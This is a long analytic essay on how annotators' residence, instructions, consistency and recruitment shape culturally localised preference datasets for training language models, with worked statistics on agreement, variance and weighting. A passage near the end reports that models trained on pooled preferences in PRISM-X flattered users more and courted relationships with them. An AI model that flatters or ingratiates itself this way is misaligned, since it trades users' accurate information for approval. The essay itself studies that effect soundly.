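Standing is the only one of the three arguments in which living in the country matters for its own sake. For knowledge, past residence may do as well, and for currency, residence is a convenient sign that someone is up to date. But the argument from standing is also the hardest for a builder to satisfy, because if everyone in a country has a claim to be heard, consulting two or three reviewers hardly begins to meet it, however long they have lived there.

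### Comparing residents with emigrants

If the arguments from knowledge and currency are right, residents and emigrants who judge the same responses should differ, and the residents should be right more often. No published preference dataset appears to have tested this. Research on migration doesn't fill the gap, because much of it compares migrants with people born in the host country. For example, *Integration gaps persist despite immigrants' value assimilation* used the European Social Survey to show that immigrants placed more weight than the native-born on conservation values, such as tradition and security. That comparison doesn't show how far the immigrants' values had diverged from those of people who stayed in their countries of origin.

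The closest study to a direct comparison is about hygiene. *Acculturation of hygiene norms among immigrants to Sweden* (Krueger, Eriksson and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 447 recent immigrants from 12 countries, including Brazil, China, Iran and Poland. The questions covered when people should wash their hands, where it is inappropriate to spit and how often people should brush their teeth. The same questions had already gone to 4,963 people living in those countries and to 203 Swedes. Sweden's norms are looser than most, so the team predicted that the immigrants' norms would fall between those of their countries of origin and those of Sweden.

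Instead, the immigrants reported stricter norms than people in the countries they had left. The researchers suggest that newcomers adopt stricter norms as a precaution, because they are unsure of the local rules and know that others may look down on them if they seem dirty. Selection is unlikely to explain the result. The immigrants held more liberal views on divorce, abortion and homosexuality than people in their home countries, so the team expected any selection effect to bring their norms closer to those of the Swedes.

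The hygiene result is a problem for anyone who plans to correct for the effects of emigration. *The social values of newly arrived immigrants in Sweden* notes that immigrants' values often fall between those of their old and new countries. If that held everywhere, a builder could at least guess the direction of the error, but on hygiene that guess would have been wrong.

The study is still only indirect evidence about preference data. Krueger and colleagues asked what people in general should do, without mentioning the home country, and a Brazilian in Malmö might describe Brazilian customs accurately while holding stricter views herself. The home-country surveys date from 2019 and the immigrant survey from May 2021, during the pandemic. The team left out the items it thought the pandemic had affected, but this may not have removed the pandemic's influence entirely. The home-country respondents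 were also younger than the immigrants, at about 25 on average against 33, and many were students.

To separate the effects of current residence and experience abroad, a study could recruit three groups from one country: people who have never lived abroad, people who live abroad now, and people who have returned. Everyone would judge the same pairs of responses in the same month, and the groups would match on age, education and home region. Emigrants and returnees have both lived abroad, so a difference between them would point to an effect of current residence. A difference between returnees and people who never left would point to an effect of experience abroad.

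The researchers would need an independent standard of correctness, because scoring everyone by agreement with the residents in the study would give those residents an unfair advantage. They could use a separate, larger sample of residents as the standard for customs, and official records for prices and rules. With just 100 people in each group and 100 pairs, they could easily detect a gap of five percentage points in accuracy, provided that individuals within a group did not vary wildly.

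A visa lottery would do better than matching, which cannot remove every difference between people who leave, stay and return. New Zealand has used ballots to choose among applicants from Samoa, Tonga and other Pacific countries, so chance largely determines which of them emigrate. Researchers could compare winners and losers several years later on questions about life in Tonga. The results would apply only to the kind of people who enter such ballots, but these are roughly the emigrants a dataset builder would meet.

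If the currency argument is right, the emigrants' accuracy should fall with each year since departure, mainly on time-sensitive questions. If everyday knowledge depends on living in the country, even recent emigrants should do worse on customs that haven't changed. If neither happened, a builder could hire emigrants for both kinds of question and could justify a residence requirement only on grounds of standing.

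## Reporting a country's norms and stating one's own preference

A woman in Amman drinks wine at home with her husband. A dataset builder shows her a prompt from someone in the same city who has invited a colleague and his wife to dinner and asks whether to serve wine. Response A recommends juice, tea and coffee, because alcohol on the table would make many guests uncomfortable. Response B recommends putting wine out beside the juice and letting the guests choose.

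If the builder asks which response better fits what people in Jordan consider appropriate, the annotator picks A, which is a norm report. If the builder asks which response she thinks is better, she picks B, which is her personal preference. Both answers are honest, but they would train a model in opposite directions.

A country's norms and a resident's own preferences often coincide, since many people want to do what their neighbours think proper. When they differ, a question that doesn't specify which to report produces data that are hard to interpret. Suppose 100 residents judge this pair. All of them know that the norm favours A, but 30 would personally choose B. Norm reports would split 100–0 and personal preferences 70–30. If half of those who prefer A and half of those who prefer B reported the norm, and the rest reported their own preference, the split would be 85–15. That matches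 neither the norm nor what people want, and the recorded choices would not show that residents had read the question in different ways. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the reward difference for an 85–15 split is about 1.73, about twice the 0.85 for 70–30.

### What residence guarantees in each case

Residence matters for a norm report because it makes the annotator likely to know the norm. A builder can also check her account against other people's. CARE's guideline assumes that annotators have lived in the culture for more than five years, which seems reasonable for this purpose. But an annotator can report a norm accurately without approving of it, belonging to the majority or still living in the country. A foreign anthropologist who has spent years in Amman may describe condolence visits better than a 19-year-old local who has never made one.

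The 19-year-old's ignorance doesn't disqualify him from stating a personal preference. His residence shows that he is one of the people whose preferences the builder wants to record. But his answer shows only what one resident prefers, so the builder needs many more people, chosen to resemble the country's population.

If the woman from Amman moves to Toronto, her reports about Jordanian dinners will stay useful for years, but her own preference will stop counting as a Jordanian resident's as soon as she leaves, even if it never changes.

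### What annotators are told to judge

Liang and colleagues wanted ArabPref to record local norms. They instructed reviewers to check whether a discouraged behaviour is one that "locals avoid or frown upon". Their instructions for the multiple-choice questions are less clear. Reviewers had to choose according to their "own cultural background" and, when several answers seemed possible, to pick the one that best matched their "experience and feeling". A Jordanian who drinks alcohol could reasonably think she should give her own preference rather than the local norm.

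Guo and colleagues report that CARE's annotators ranked responses by cultural appropriateness, but the annotators' rating instructions don't mention culture. The instructions were to rank responses "in order of your preference to its quality", consider accuracy, relevance and detail, and rely on the reference answer. This is closer to grading against an answer key than to reporting a norm or stating a personal preference. If the reference answer recommended juice, an annotator who followed the instructions would have to mark response B down, whatever she thought of it.

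For Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues clearly wanted each annotator's own preference. They told annotators to "rely solely on your own opinion and personal preferences" and to ignore what the company or other people might value. They contrast this with the usual practice of giving annotators an external list of criteria, or rubric, to apply. They also told annotators not to let news articles or social media trends influence them, which is hard to obey because people's opinions about politics or religion come partly from such sources.

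Asking annotators what is appropriate in their culture is easily confused with asking what they prefer themselves. Havaldar and colleagues describe the annotators for their evaluation benchmark as choosing replies according to their "personal set of accepted norms and behaviors", but the instructions asked for the most appropriate reply "for your culture". A Korean employee who wishes people spoke more bluntly to their bosses might answer the two questions differently.

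| Source | Kind of data | What annotators had to judge | Kind of answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | Preference dataset (test data) | Whether locals prefer one behaviour and avoid the other | Norm report |
| Guo and colleagues | Preference dataset | Accuracy, relevance and detail, with a reference answer | Mark against a reference |
| Zhang and colleagues | Preference dataset | Which response they themselves prefer | Personal preference |
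| Havaldar and colleagues | Benchmark | Which reply best suits the culture they grew up in | Norm report |

Developers often combine datasets, and Liang and colleagues trained some models on ArabPref and CARE together. This is fairly safe because both datasets reward accurate descriptions of customs. Adding Community Alignment would be riskier because its "chosen" responses record what individuals liked, and the training method would treat the labels from all three datasets the same way.

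### Who writes the rubric

Developers usually write the criteria, and annotators apply them. CARE's instructions told annotators to score correct answers higher if they had more useful detail. This does little harm for a question about Confucius's birthplace. But if the question is what to write to a bereaved colleague, a Japanese annotator might find a long, detailed answer tactless. If she followed the rubric, she would still score it higher, and the dataset would record the developers' preference for detail as a Japanese one.

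Examples in a guideline can have the same effect. CARE's guideline used *laowai* ("foreigner") to illustrate a sensitive question, and gave an example of a good answer, which explained that the word isn't derogatory. Most Chinese speakers may well agree, but an annotator who has often heard the word used as a sneer would learn which answer the team expected before rating anything.

ArabPref excludes neutral behaviours, which makes sense for a dataset of contrasts, but this removes the subjects on which a country has no fixed rule. A model trained only on the remaining data might answer as if Jordanians had an established view on everything from voice notes to taxi seats.

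Asking annotators for their personal preferences reduces the developer's influence but does not remove it. For example, Community Alignment's auditors would probably have given a low grade to an annotator who truthfully explained that a response "felt right".

### What the agreement scores measure

Builders often cite inter-annotator agreement, a measure of how far different people give the same judgements, as evidence of quality. Guo and colleagues compared the main annotators' scores with the second raters' using Krippendorff's alpha:

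α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. CARE's alphas are high, at 0.84 for Chinese, 0.86 for Arab and 0.92 for Japanese culture.

CARE's alpha values are high partly because the answers varied so much in quality. Suppose two raters always differ by one point. If their scores are spread evenly from 1 to 10, the expected squared difference between two randomly chosen scores is 16.5, and alpha is 1 − 1/16.5, or 0.94. If every answer is good and the scores are spread evenly from 7 to 10, the expected squared difference is 2.5, and alpha falls to 0.60, although the raters still differ by one point. CARE's nine models ranged from weak to strong, so its alpha mainly shows that raters could tell bad answers from good ones. It is weaker evidence that they would agree on which of two good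 answers was more Japanese.

The raters also shared a reference answer. The two groups' scores correlated at 0.89 to 0.93, but GPT-4o matched native speakers just as closely when it had a reference answer. This suggests that much of the agreement came from the reference, and that native speakers had already supplied the local knowledge when they prepared it.

Liang and colleagues report that ArabPref's annotators agreed in 90.1 per cent of cases, but this figure is not corrected for chance. Reviewers accepted 84.75 per cent of pairs overall, and two people accepting pairs at random at that rate would agree 74 per cent of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the most that was possible above chance. Here that gives (0.901 − 0.741) / (1 − 0.741), or about 0.62, which is less impressive than 90.1 per cent. This is a rough estimate, because acceptance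 rates varied greatly between countries.

The team reports a kappa of 0.693 for the multiple-choice questions, which by a common convention counts as substantial agreement. If answers were spread evenly over four options, making chance agreement 25 per cent, annotators agreed about 77 per cent of the time. Some of the remaining disagreement may have been legitimate, because the reviewers reported that certain questions had more than one acceptable answer. The team reduced those questions to three options.

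### What people can agree on without sharing it

High agreement among norm reports is good evidence that a norm exists and that people know it, but not that they share the value behind it. In the Amman example, all 100 residents would report that hosts shouldn't serve wine, yet 30 of them would still rather have it on the table.

People can even agree on a norm that few of them support, which social psychologists call pluralistic ignorance. If most residents privately see nothing wrong with serving wine but believe their neighbours would be shocked, they will not serve it, and each will take the others' behaviour as proof that they disapprove. Norm reports would then be accurate about what people do but badly wrong about what they think.

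A norm report can also repeat a stereotype. Havaldar and colleagues found that their Dutch annotators favoured directness and their Japanese annotators politeness, which matches earlier research. This could mean that the method works, or that the Dutch annotators, for example, chose the answers they had always heard were Dutch. The second explanation is possible because there were only three annotators per country, and they were told to consider the dynamics of their own culture. Personal preferences are less open to this problem, because people can state them without describing a nation.

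Some norms mainly reflect the views of the people with the power to set them. One of ArabPref's topics is how to address domestic workers respectfully. A reviewer who employs a maid can accurately report what employers consider respectful, but the maid might describe something else. Another topic is respect for the monarchy. Where criticising a king can lead to prison, every resident will report that people should speak of him respectfully, so we can't infer from their agreement how many admire him. More years of residence would make reports of these norms more accurate, but wouldn't show whether the people expected to follow them agree with them.

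Knowing a norm does not settle what a model should recommend. In a typical ArabPref prompt, a user asks what to do, and the chosen response is advice to follow the norm. That advice is usually right for a visitor who wants to avoid giving offence, but a resident who knows the norm and is wondering whether to ignore it may need a different answer.

*Whose Norms?* (Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea, 2026) introduces a benchmark of conflicts between social norms and personal preferences. In one item, a guest at an Indian dinner wants to start while the food is hot, but the norm is to wait for the host. The model has to choose between following the norm and allowing the preference. In versions where both people would rather ignore the norm, most models allowed the preference more often, but Mistral-7B still almost always chose the norm. A model that behaved like Mistral-7B would recommend juice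 in Amman even if the host and both guests had said they wanted wine.

The same study found that post-training made Llama more likely to allow the preference and Mistral more likely to favour the norm. Post-training can therefore move a model in either direction, and a dataset that always labels conformity as the better answer would presumably move it towards conformity. However, these models weren't trained on norm reports from residents, so the result doesn't show what such data would do. When Borah and colleagues put similar conflicts to people in five countries, participants agreed least about scenarios set in their own country. This may mean that residents often bend rules that look simple from abroad.

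### Whether the answers are preferences at all

A builder who wants personal preferences assumes that annotators have them. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that annotators often don't. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) They draw on survey research from the 1960s, in which people gave almost unrelated answers, called non-attitudes, when interviewers repeated the same political question months later. Other research shows that people often construct a preference on the spot, so they choose differently when the same outcome is described as "90% survival" or "10% mortality".

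The team looked for inconsistency in two existing datasets. In PRISM, whose participants scored chatbot responses on a 100-point scale, they found 683 cases in which one person had rated two nearly identical exchanges. The scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of them, or 20 per cent. In 44 of those cases the prompt, response and model were identical, and the scores differed by 35 points on average.

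The researchers classified 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. They attributed four to problems with the rating task, and thought the last was a genuine but unsettled view. One participant rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

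The classification can't show how common non-attitudes are, because the team started from cases it already knew to be inconsistent. The team also reports that every inconsistency on generic content was a non-attitude, but this follows from its definition, which uses the content to tell non-attitudes from constructed preferences. In addition, PRISM's participants rated several responses side by side. A plain greeting might deserve 10 points beside three warmer ones and 100 beside three failed responses, and the difference would reflect the change in comparison rather than the lack of a preference.

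In the other dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. They rated requests rather than choosing between responses, so their ratings are only indirect evidence about preference data. Three pairs of prompts had the same meaning but different wording, and the two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 47 of 281 comparisons (17 per cent). One person rated a request for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls 100 in one wording and 0 in another.

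The researchers then examined whether such inconsistency affects combined ratings. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6 per cent of prompts. The more consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average than the less consistent half. If the two halves contributed equally, removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by about 6.6 points, not the 13 that the paper's summary attributes to filtering.

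### How far the critique reaches

Defenders of current practice can reply that inconsistent answers still contain information. Someone who chooses A over B three times out of four has a weak preference for A, and the Bradley–Terry model can represent that. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this argument for constructed preferences, but not for people with no view at all or for answers that depend on wording a model shouldn't learn from.

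Errors cancel out across many annotators only if they are as likely to go one way as the other. The PluriHarms result suggests they aren't, since inconsistent people gave lower harm ratings. But that result may also reflect how inconsistency is measured. Someone who rates nearly every prompt between 90 and 100 can hardly ever be inconsistent by 15 points, so strict raters will look consistent whether or not they have thought harder. Filtering would then remove lenient people and keep strict ones, which in a culturally localised dataset could tilt a country's recorded preferences towards its most disapproving residents. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves reward models, and on this evidence builders should measure inconsistency without automatically discarding inconsistent annotators.

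Carelessness is a simpler explanation and probably accounts for some cases. One PRISM participant gave scores of 47 and 1, on separate occasions, to a response that merely repeated the prompt. But the researchers report that inconsistency persisted among annotators who passed attention checks. Demographic, ideological and psychological characteristics also predicted almost none of the inconsistency, so there is little reason to expect a residence requirement to select people with steadier preferences.

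In experiments on choice blindness, researchers secretly swap the option a person chose for the one they rejected, and many people don't notice and go on to justify a choice they never made. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) found that preference annotators didn't notice such swaps either. Reward models trained on the resulting unstable labels showed no change on standard measures, so a developer would have had no warning. Written explanations, such as those in Community Alignment, are therefore weaker evidence that a preference was settled, because people can explain choices they didn't make.

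Norm reports should be less vulnerable to this critique. A Jordanian who knows that hosts don't usually serve wine is recalling a fact and will probably give the same answer next month, whereas her preference between two polite paragraphs about a school project may change within hours. Residents' answers are therefore likely to be most stable in the datasets where their local knowledge is most useful.

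Repeating questions can't show whether annotators understood them as the builder intended. Someone who always takes "better" to mean "more proper" will answer consistently but report norms when the builder wanted preferences. If Indian annotators tended to read the question this way and French annotators didn't, the data would show a difference between the two countries caused by the question's wording.

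To check whether annotators' own preferences differ from the norms they report, a builder could take a sample of items and ask annotators both which response they prefer and which one most people in their country would consider appropriate. The median Community Alignment annotator made 67 comparisons, so adding the extra question to ten of them would mean about 15 per cent more judgements. Repeating a few of the ten a week later would show which answers had stayed the same.

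## How much residents of one country disagree, and who gets recruited

If all Italians preferred the same responses, a builder could record the country's preferences by asking any ten of them. The more Italians differ, the more of them the builder has to ask, and the more the result depends on who agrees to take part.

### A survey in five countries

Zhang and colleagues measured these differences in the survey they ran alongside Community Alignment. YouGov recruited 3,000 adults in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each sample matched its country's population on age, gender, education and region, and the American sample also matched on race.

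Each participant saw 20 everyday requests, drawn at random from a pool of 60, such as "Who were the Normans?", "Help me talk to my mom" and a question about how to toast a groom the user once dated. For each prompt, participants chose their preferred response from four short ones. One was the default answer from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The same model generated the other three to differ on a single value dimension, with one at each end and a balanced one in the middle.

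For 70 per cent of the prompts, the team used one of two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the long-running World Values Survey. One dimension runs from traditional values, such as religion, family ties and deference to authority, to secular-rational values, which put less weight on all three. The other runs from survival values, such as economic and physical security, to self-expression values, such as individual autonomy, tolerance and a say in decisions. These two dimensions had stood out in an exploratory study of about 200 people per country, who also wrote the responses they would have liked to receive.

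The team gave a choice 1 point if the chosen response was secular-rational or self-expressive, 0.5 if it was balanced, and 0 if it was traditional or survival-oriented. Each participant's score on a dimension was the average over their choices, excluding any prompt where they picked the default answer.

In all five countries, scores clustered around the balanced middle, but substantial numbers of people fell into each of the four combinations of values. The distributions looked much the same in every country, and the two dimensions did not explain differences between countries.

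This is surprising because Inglehart and Welzel had found that the same dimensions separate countries well. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the results differ because of the questions. People answering the World Values Survey say how important God is in their lives, whether abortion is justifiable and how proud they are of their nationality. The Meta survey used requests for help with things like a blog headline or a present for a niece. If they are right, a country's position in a values survey is a poor guide to what its residents want when they ask a chatbot for everyday help.

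The team acknowledges that the survey's sixty prompts cannot cover everything people ask, and that other value dimensions might have separated the countries. It also notes that participants judged answers to other people's questions and may have chosen answers for reasons unrelated to values, such as tone.

Country did predict how often participants picked the default answer. Americans picked it 61 per cent of the time, Italians 53 per cent, the French 51 per cent, Brazilians 45 per cent and Indians 35 per cent. People choosing at random would have picked it 25 per cent of the time. Perhaps the default style suits Americans best, or the translations were less appealing than the English originals. More participants in some countries may also have clicked without reading, which would pull those countries' figures towards 25 per cent.

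### How much of the spread could be chance

The scores probably exaggerate how far people's settled values differ, because each score is based on very few choices. About 14 of each participant's 20 prompts used the two dimensions, or about seven per dimension if the two were equally common. Americans chose the default answer on most of these, which left them fewer than three scored choices per dimension, compared with between four and five for Indians.

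If someone with no relevant values picks at random among the three remaining responses, the standard deviation of a single choice (its typical distance from the average) is 0.41. Averaging n choices divides this by the square root of n, which gives about 0.25 for the American participants and 0.19 for the Indian ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, that is enough to scatter people with no relevant values across all four combinations.

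Residents of the same country did choose different responses to the same prompts, and a preference dataset would record those differences whether or not they were stable. But the survey can't distinguish lasting disagreement between people from differences that arise because people would choose differently if asked again.

### What values research has found

Cross-cultural psychologists have been measuring the same thing for longer. They divide the total variance in people's answers into the part that comes from differences between country averages and the part that comes from differences among people in the same country.

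*Does Country Equate with Culture?* (Taras, Steel and Kirkman, 2016) combined 558 studies that used Geert Hofstede's framework of cultural values. The framework covers individualism, acceptance of unequal power, discomfort with uncertainty, and "masculinity", meaning an emphasis on competition over care. About 79 to 84 per cent of the variance on these four dimensions was within countries, and the rest was between them.

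These percentages describe variation among the averages of whole samples, such as one study's students or managers. Averaging hides the differences among people in a sample, so country would probably explain less of the variation among individuals. Taras and colleagues cite a re-analysis of Hofstede's own data in which country explained only 1 to 7 per cent of the variance in people's answers to single questions. On the other hand, they merged some countries for lack of data. They treated the Arab countries as one unit, for example, so differences between Lebanon and Saudi Arabia counted as variation within a "country".

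Other researchers have worked with individual answers from the start. Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, used three survey datasets, the largest covering 84,887 people in 62 countries. They found more agreement than disagreement between countries about which values matter most. People nearly everywhere gave high importance to values associated with autonomy, close relationships and competence. Only conformity values showed the pattern expected if each country had its own shared outlook. Smith and Bond (2019), in *Cultures and Persons*, report that in this line of research, differences between nations account for 6 to 26 per cent of the variance, depending on the value.

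*Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation* collected concrete examples that people gave of each value, to test whether abstract words hide differences between countries. A Brazilian and a Briton, for instance, could both value "security" but mean different things by it. Most of the examples also varied more within countries than between them, and people could usually match examples from another country to the right value.

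Other groupings may explain more than country does. Taras and colleagues found that seven occupational groups accounted for roughly half the variance in acceptance of unequal power. They suggest that a Manhattan lawyer's work-related values may be closer to those of a lawyer in Shanghai than to those of a construction worker a few blocks away. They also recommend grouping people by conditions such as economic freedom, corruption and crime. But these are largely characteristics of countries, so this part of their evidence suggests that countries with similar conditions have similar values, not that country is unimportant.

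They make an exception for language, food and traditions, where they accept that country may be the best way to group people. Their findings therefore make an annotator's residence weaker evidence of her values, but not of her knowledge of customs.

### The case for national averages

Smith and Bond accept that individuals vary much more than nations do, but they defend using national scores, mainly because the scores predict other facts about nations. They cite a review that found 87 significant relationships between individualism and other national measures. They also draw on Shalom Schwartz's argument that a society's culture is not the average of its members' values. On this view, culture is an underlying influence that people can infer from laws, schools, family life and language, and it can exist without agreement about values.

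This seems a good defence of using national scores to compare institutions, but it is little help to a builder who wants to know what residents would choose. Smith and Bond themselves say that the scores do not predict how individuals in a sample will behave.

The ecological fallacy is the mistake of assuming that a finding about groups also holds for individuals. The sociologist William Robinson gave the classic example in 1950. American states with more immigrants had higher literacy rates, yet immigrants were less likely to be literate than people born in the country. Immigrants had tended to settle in states where the native-born population was more literate.

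People can make the same mistake with a preference dataset. Suppose annotators in more religious countries choose deferential responses more often, on average. The religious annotators in each country may not be the ones choosing them. The preference might come from older people, or from people in jobs with strict hierarchies. If so, a model that gave deferential answers to every religious user would be wrong about many of them.

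A simpler version of the error is to treat a country's average as a description of each resident. A made-up example shows how far this can mislead. Say that people in two equally large countries score between 0 and 1 on some value, with averages of 0.45 and 0.55 and a standard deviation of 0.2 in each. Each average lies 0.05 from the overall average of 0.5, so the variance between countries is 0.05², or 0.0025. The variance within them is 0.2², or 0.04. The share between countries is therefore

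0.0025 / (0.0025 + 0.04) ≈ 0.06, or about 6 per cent.

If scores follow a bell curve, a random person from the higher country outscores a random person from the lower one about 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss. About 40 per cent of people in the higher country score below 0.5, so they are closer to the other country's average than to their own. If a model were tuned to each country's average, the other country's version would suit those people better. At 26 per cent, the top of the range that Smith and Bond report, the person from the higher country would score higher about 80 per cent of the time.

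The same example shows why a small share can matter. With 100 people from each country, a researcher would almost always find the averages in the right order, but with ten from each, the order would be reversed about 13 per cent of the time. The relative gap is wider at the extremes, with 6.7 per cent of people scoring above 0.85 in the higher country against 2.3 per cent in the other. That difference should matter to a developer if those are the people who find a certain joke unforgivable.

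Inconsistent answers also make country look less important than it is, because they add to the variation within countries but hardly affect country averages. If half the variance within each country in the example came from people answering inconsistently, the true share between countries would be about 11 per cent instead of 6. This could apply to the Meta survey, where each score depended on so few choices.

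The shares also change over time. *Worldwide divergence of values* found that disagreement has been rising within some countries and falling within others, with no general trend. A measurement of how divided a country's residents are will therefore go out of date, just as their knowledge of prices and slang does.

### Offence and safety

Country seems to matter more when people judge what is offensive. In 2024, Davani, Díaz and colleagues released D3CODE, a dataset in which more than 4,000 people in 21 countries judged how offensive about 4,500 sentences were. Judgements differed substantially between eight world regions, and the annotators' moral values helped to explain the differences. Neither D3CODE nor the next example is a preference dataset, because annotators labelled single texts instead of choosing between responses.

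CREHate, also from 2024, contains English-language social media posts that people in Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States labelled as hateful or not. All five countries' labels matched on only 56 per cent of the posts, and labels from the two countries that disagreed most differed on 26 per cent.

Some of that disagreement would have appeared even if the countries were identical. If 60 per cent of people in every country considered a post hateful, and five people in each country voted on it, the majority in any one country would call it hateful about 68 per cent of the time. All five countries would reach the same verdict only 15 per cent of the time. The differences in CREHate were statistically significant, so chance can't explain all of them, but the 56 per cent figure alone exaggerates the effect of country.

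CREHate also includes some posts found by searching for words that are hateful in particular countries. Someone in Johannesburg may fail to flag a Singaporean slur because she has never heard it, though she would object as strongly as any Singaporean if she knew what it meant. In such cases, country matters because it affects what annotators know, and residence predicts that better than it predicts anything else about them.

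Subject matter may explain much of the contrast with Meta's results. *Progressing Discourse From “How Much a Human’s Life is Cultural?”* (2025) analysed answers from about 147,000 people in 88 countries. Country made the most difference to religious values, sexuality, social capital (such as trust in other people) and beliefs about outsiders. It made less difference to economic values, views of science and technology, and the qualities people want children to have. Hateful posts are often about religion, sexuality or outsiders, while requests for productivity tips rarely are.

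A builder who wants to capture national differences should therefore ask about subjects on which countries differ. CARE and the ready-made prompts in Community Alignment mostly leave out such subjects, so if either shows little difference between countries, the choice of questions could be the reason.

### Who takes part

When residents disagree, a dataset can represent them only if the right mixture of people takes part. For Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues gave the data-labelling company targets for age, gender, education and ethnicity in each country. They wanted the annotators to match the country's users of generative AI rather than its whole population. Where they had no ethnicity figures for AI users, they used the census or the best alternative.

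The company could usually invite the right mixture of people, but not everyone it invited did the work. In India, 69 per cent of the final annotators were men, 74 per cent were aged 18 to 34, and about 82 per cent had finished post-secondary education. People over 55 in all five countries had trouble with the annotation software, and some needed help by live video call. The team also says crowdworkers tend to be well educated.

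The sample was still this skewed after the second wave of recruitment, so the team also selected a smaller group in each country that came closer to the targets for age, gender and ethnicity. To select these groups, the team used an algorithm that other researchers developed to choose members of citizens' assemblies. The table gives figures for all annotators first, then for the balanced group.

| Country | Annotators | Men | Aged 18 to 34 | Aged 55 or over | Finished post-secondary education |
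|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 703 → 575 | 56% → 53% | 51% → 49% | 8% → 8% | 74% → 73% |
| France | 505 → 225 | 50% → 49% | 45% → 33% | 8% → 17% | 77% → 79% |
| India | 1,192 → 775 | 69% → 54% | 74% → 67% | 4% → 6% | 82% → 74% |
| Italy | 531 → 290 | 56% → 53% | 48% → 37% | 9% → 16% | 75% → 71% |
| United States | 672 → 350 | 55% → 55% | 42% → 40% | 12% → 18% | 77% → 77% |

Balancing worked well for gender in India and for age in France and Italy, although the share of over-55s in those two countries was still more than five percentage points off target. It also discarded a lot of data. The five balanced groups contain 2,215 of the 3,603 annotators, and France lost more than half of its annotators.

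Balancing the groups hardly changed their education levels. At least 71 per cent of every balanced group had finished post-secondary education, and in France the balanced group was slightly more educated than the full one. The team had hoped to balance education too but found it the hardest characteristic to match, and warns users not to treat the balanced groups as fully representative.

Whether a group is balanced also depends on the population it is meant to represent. Two-thirds of the balanced Indian group are under 35, a far larger share than among all Indian adults, presumably because AI users in India are young. Matching current users makes sense for a company that wants to please them, but is less suitable for a model that will answer questions for a whole country, including people who have never used a chatbot but whose bank or clinic now uses one.

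The team recorded political views only for information and did not balance the groups by them. In the full Italian sample, 27 per cent of annotators placed themselves on the left and 9 per cent on the right. In the balanced group, the figures were 24 and 10 per cent. Parties of the right won Italy's 2022 general election, so the annotators seem politically different from the electorate, although about half of them declined to answer or didn't think of themselves in those terms.

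A skewed sample can reverse a result. Suppose, for illustration, that 70 per cent of Indian graduates prefer response A but only 40 per cent of other Indian adults do. In a sample with 82 per cent graduates, about 65 per cent of annotators would choose A. If graduates make up 15 per cent of the adult population, only about 45 per cent of all adults would choose it. The dataset would then misreport the majority preference, even though every annotator lives in India and answered honestly.

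Researchers can correct part of this by weighting, which means counting some people's choices more than others'. Giving men and women equal influence in the full Indian sample would mean counting each woman's choices about 1.7 times and each man's about 0.7 times. The result would be roughly as precise as one from 1,000 equally weighted people, and so more precise than if researchers discarded annotators until 775 remained. Weighting is riskier for small groups. Only about 50 of the Indian annotators were 55 or over, and giving them the influence of several hundred people would magnify any unusual preferences among them.

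Neither method can bring in people who never took part. A 60-year-old woman in Lucknow who signs up with a data-labelling company, reads instructions in English and can use the software probably differs from most 60-year-old women in Lucknow, and counting her answers twice would not remove that difference. YouGov's samples may have a milder form of the same problem, because matching people on education and region does not guarantee that those who answer online surveys think like those who don't.

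### How the choice of raters affects everyone else

PRISM, by Kirk and colleagues, was an early attempt to record whose preferences a dataset contains. Its participants scored responses from 21 language models, all from 2023 or earlier. The team recruited 300 people in Britain and 300 in the United States to match each country's census on age, gender and ethnicity. In most other countries, it set a quota only for gender.

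Kirk and colleagues used the British and American data to simulate different small groups of raters choosing a model for everyone, then worked out how well the chosen model would have suited the rest of the population. They concluded that it matters whose preferences determine the choice.

Suppose graduates rate chatbot X at 80 out of 100 and chatbot Y at 70, while everyone else rates X at 40 and Y at 65. A panel of graduates would choose X, leaving graduates 10 points better off than with Y and everyone else 25 points worse off. Adding more graduates would only make the panel more certain to choose X. A panel with equal numbers of graduates and others would choose Y, because its average ratings would be 60 for X and 67.5 for Y.

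The PRISM test was a simulation based on existing ratings, and it chose among finished models, which is simpler than training a new one. But a builder who can't recruit a representative sample could at least use this method to estimate who loses most from the sample they have.

### One model for everyone, or one for each person

If people differ so much, one might expect a model trained on each person's own choices to please them far more than a model trained on everyone's. *PRISM-X* tested this two years later with its 530 returning participants, from 52 countries. Each of them talked to four versions of a chatbot side by side without knowing which was which:

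- a small Llama model with no extra training
- a Llama model with a description of the participant in its prompt
- a model trained with DPO on the pooled preferences of PRISM's participants
- a model trained on the same preferences that also learned a separate adjustment for each participant

Participants preferred both specially trained models to the other two, but the model with individual adjustments did only marginally better than the one trained on pooled preferences. Much of what the models learned in training was apparently common to people in many countries.

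The trained models wrote more, flattered users more and tried harder to build a relationship with them. People rewarded these habits in short conversations, though the researchers worry about their long-term effects. This shared preference is not especially cultural, so it is poor evidence that people in 52 countries share the same values. Two people who disagree about religion may both enjoy a longer and warmer answer.

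The individual adjustments might also have added little for technical reasons. PRISM contains about 46 ratings per person, which is not much data for learning someone's tastes, and the original responses may have been too alike to reveal many differences. The experiment used one small model and one method of personalising it. The participants who came back after two years may also have been unusually fond of chatbots. None of the four versions was trained on a single country's preferences, so the study can't show whether Mexicans would have liked a model trained only on Mexicans' preferences more than the pooled one.

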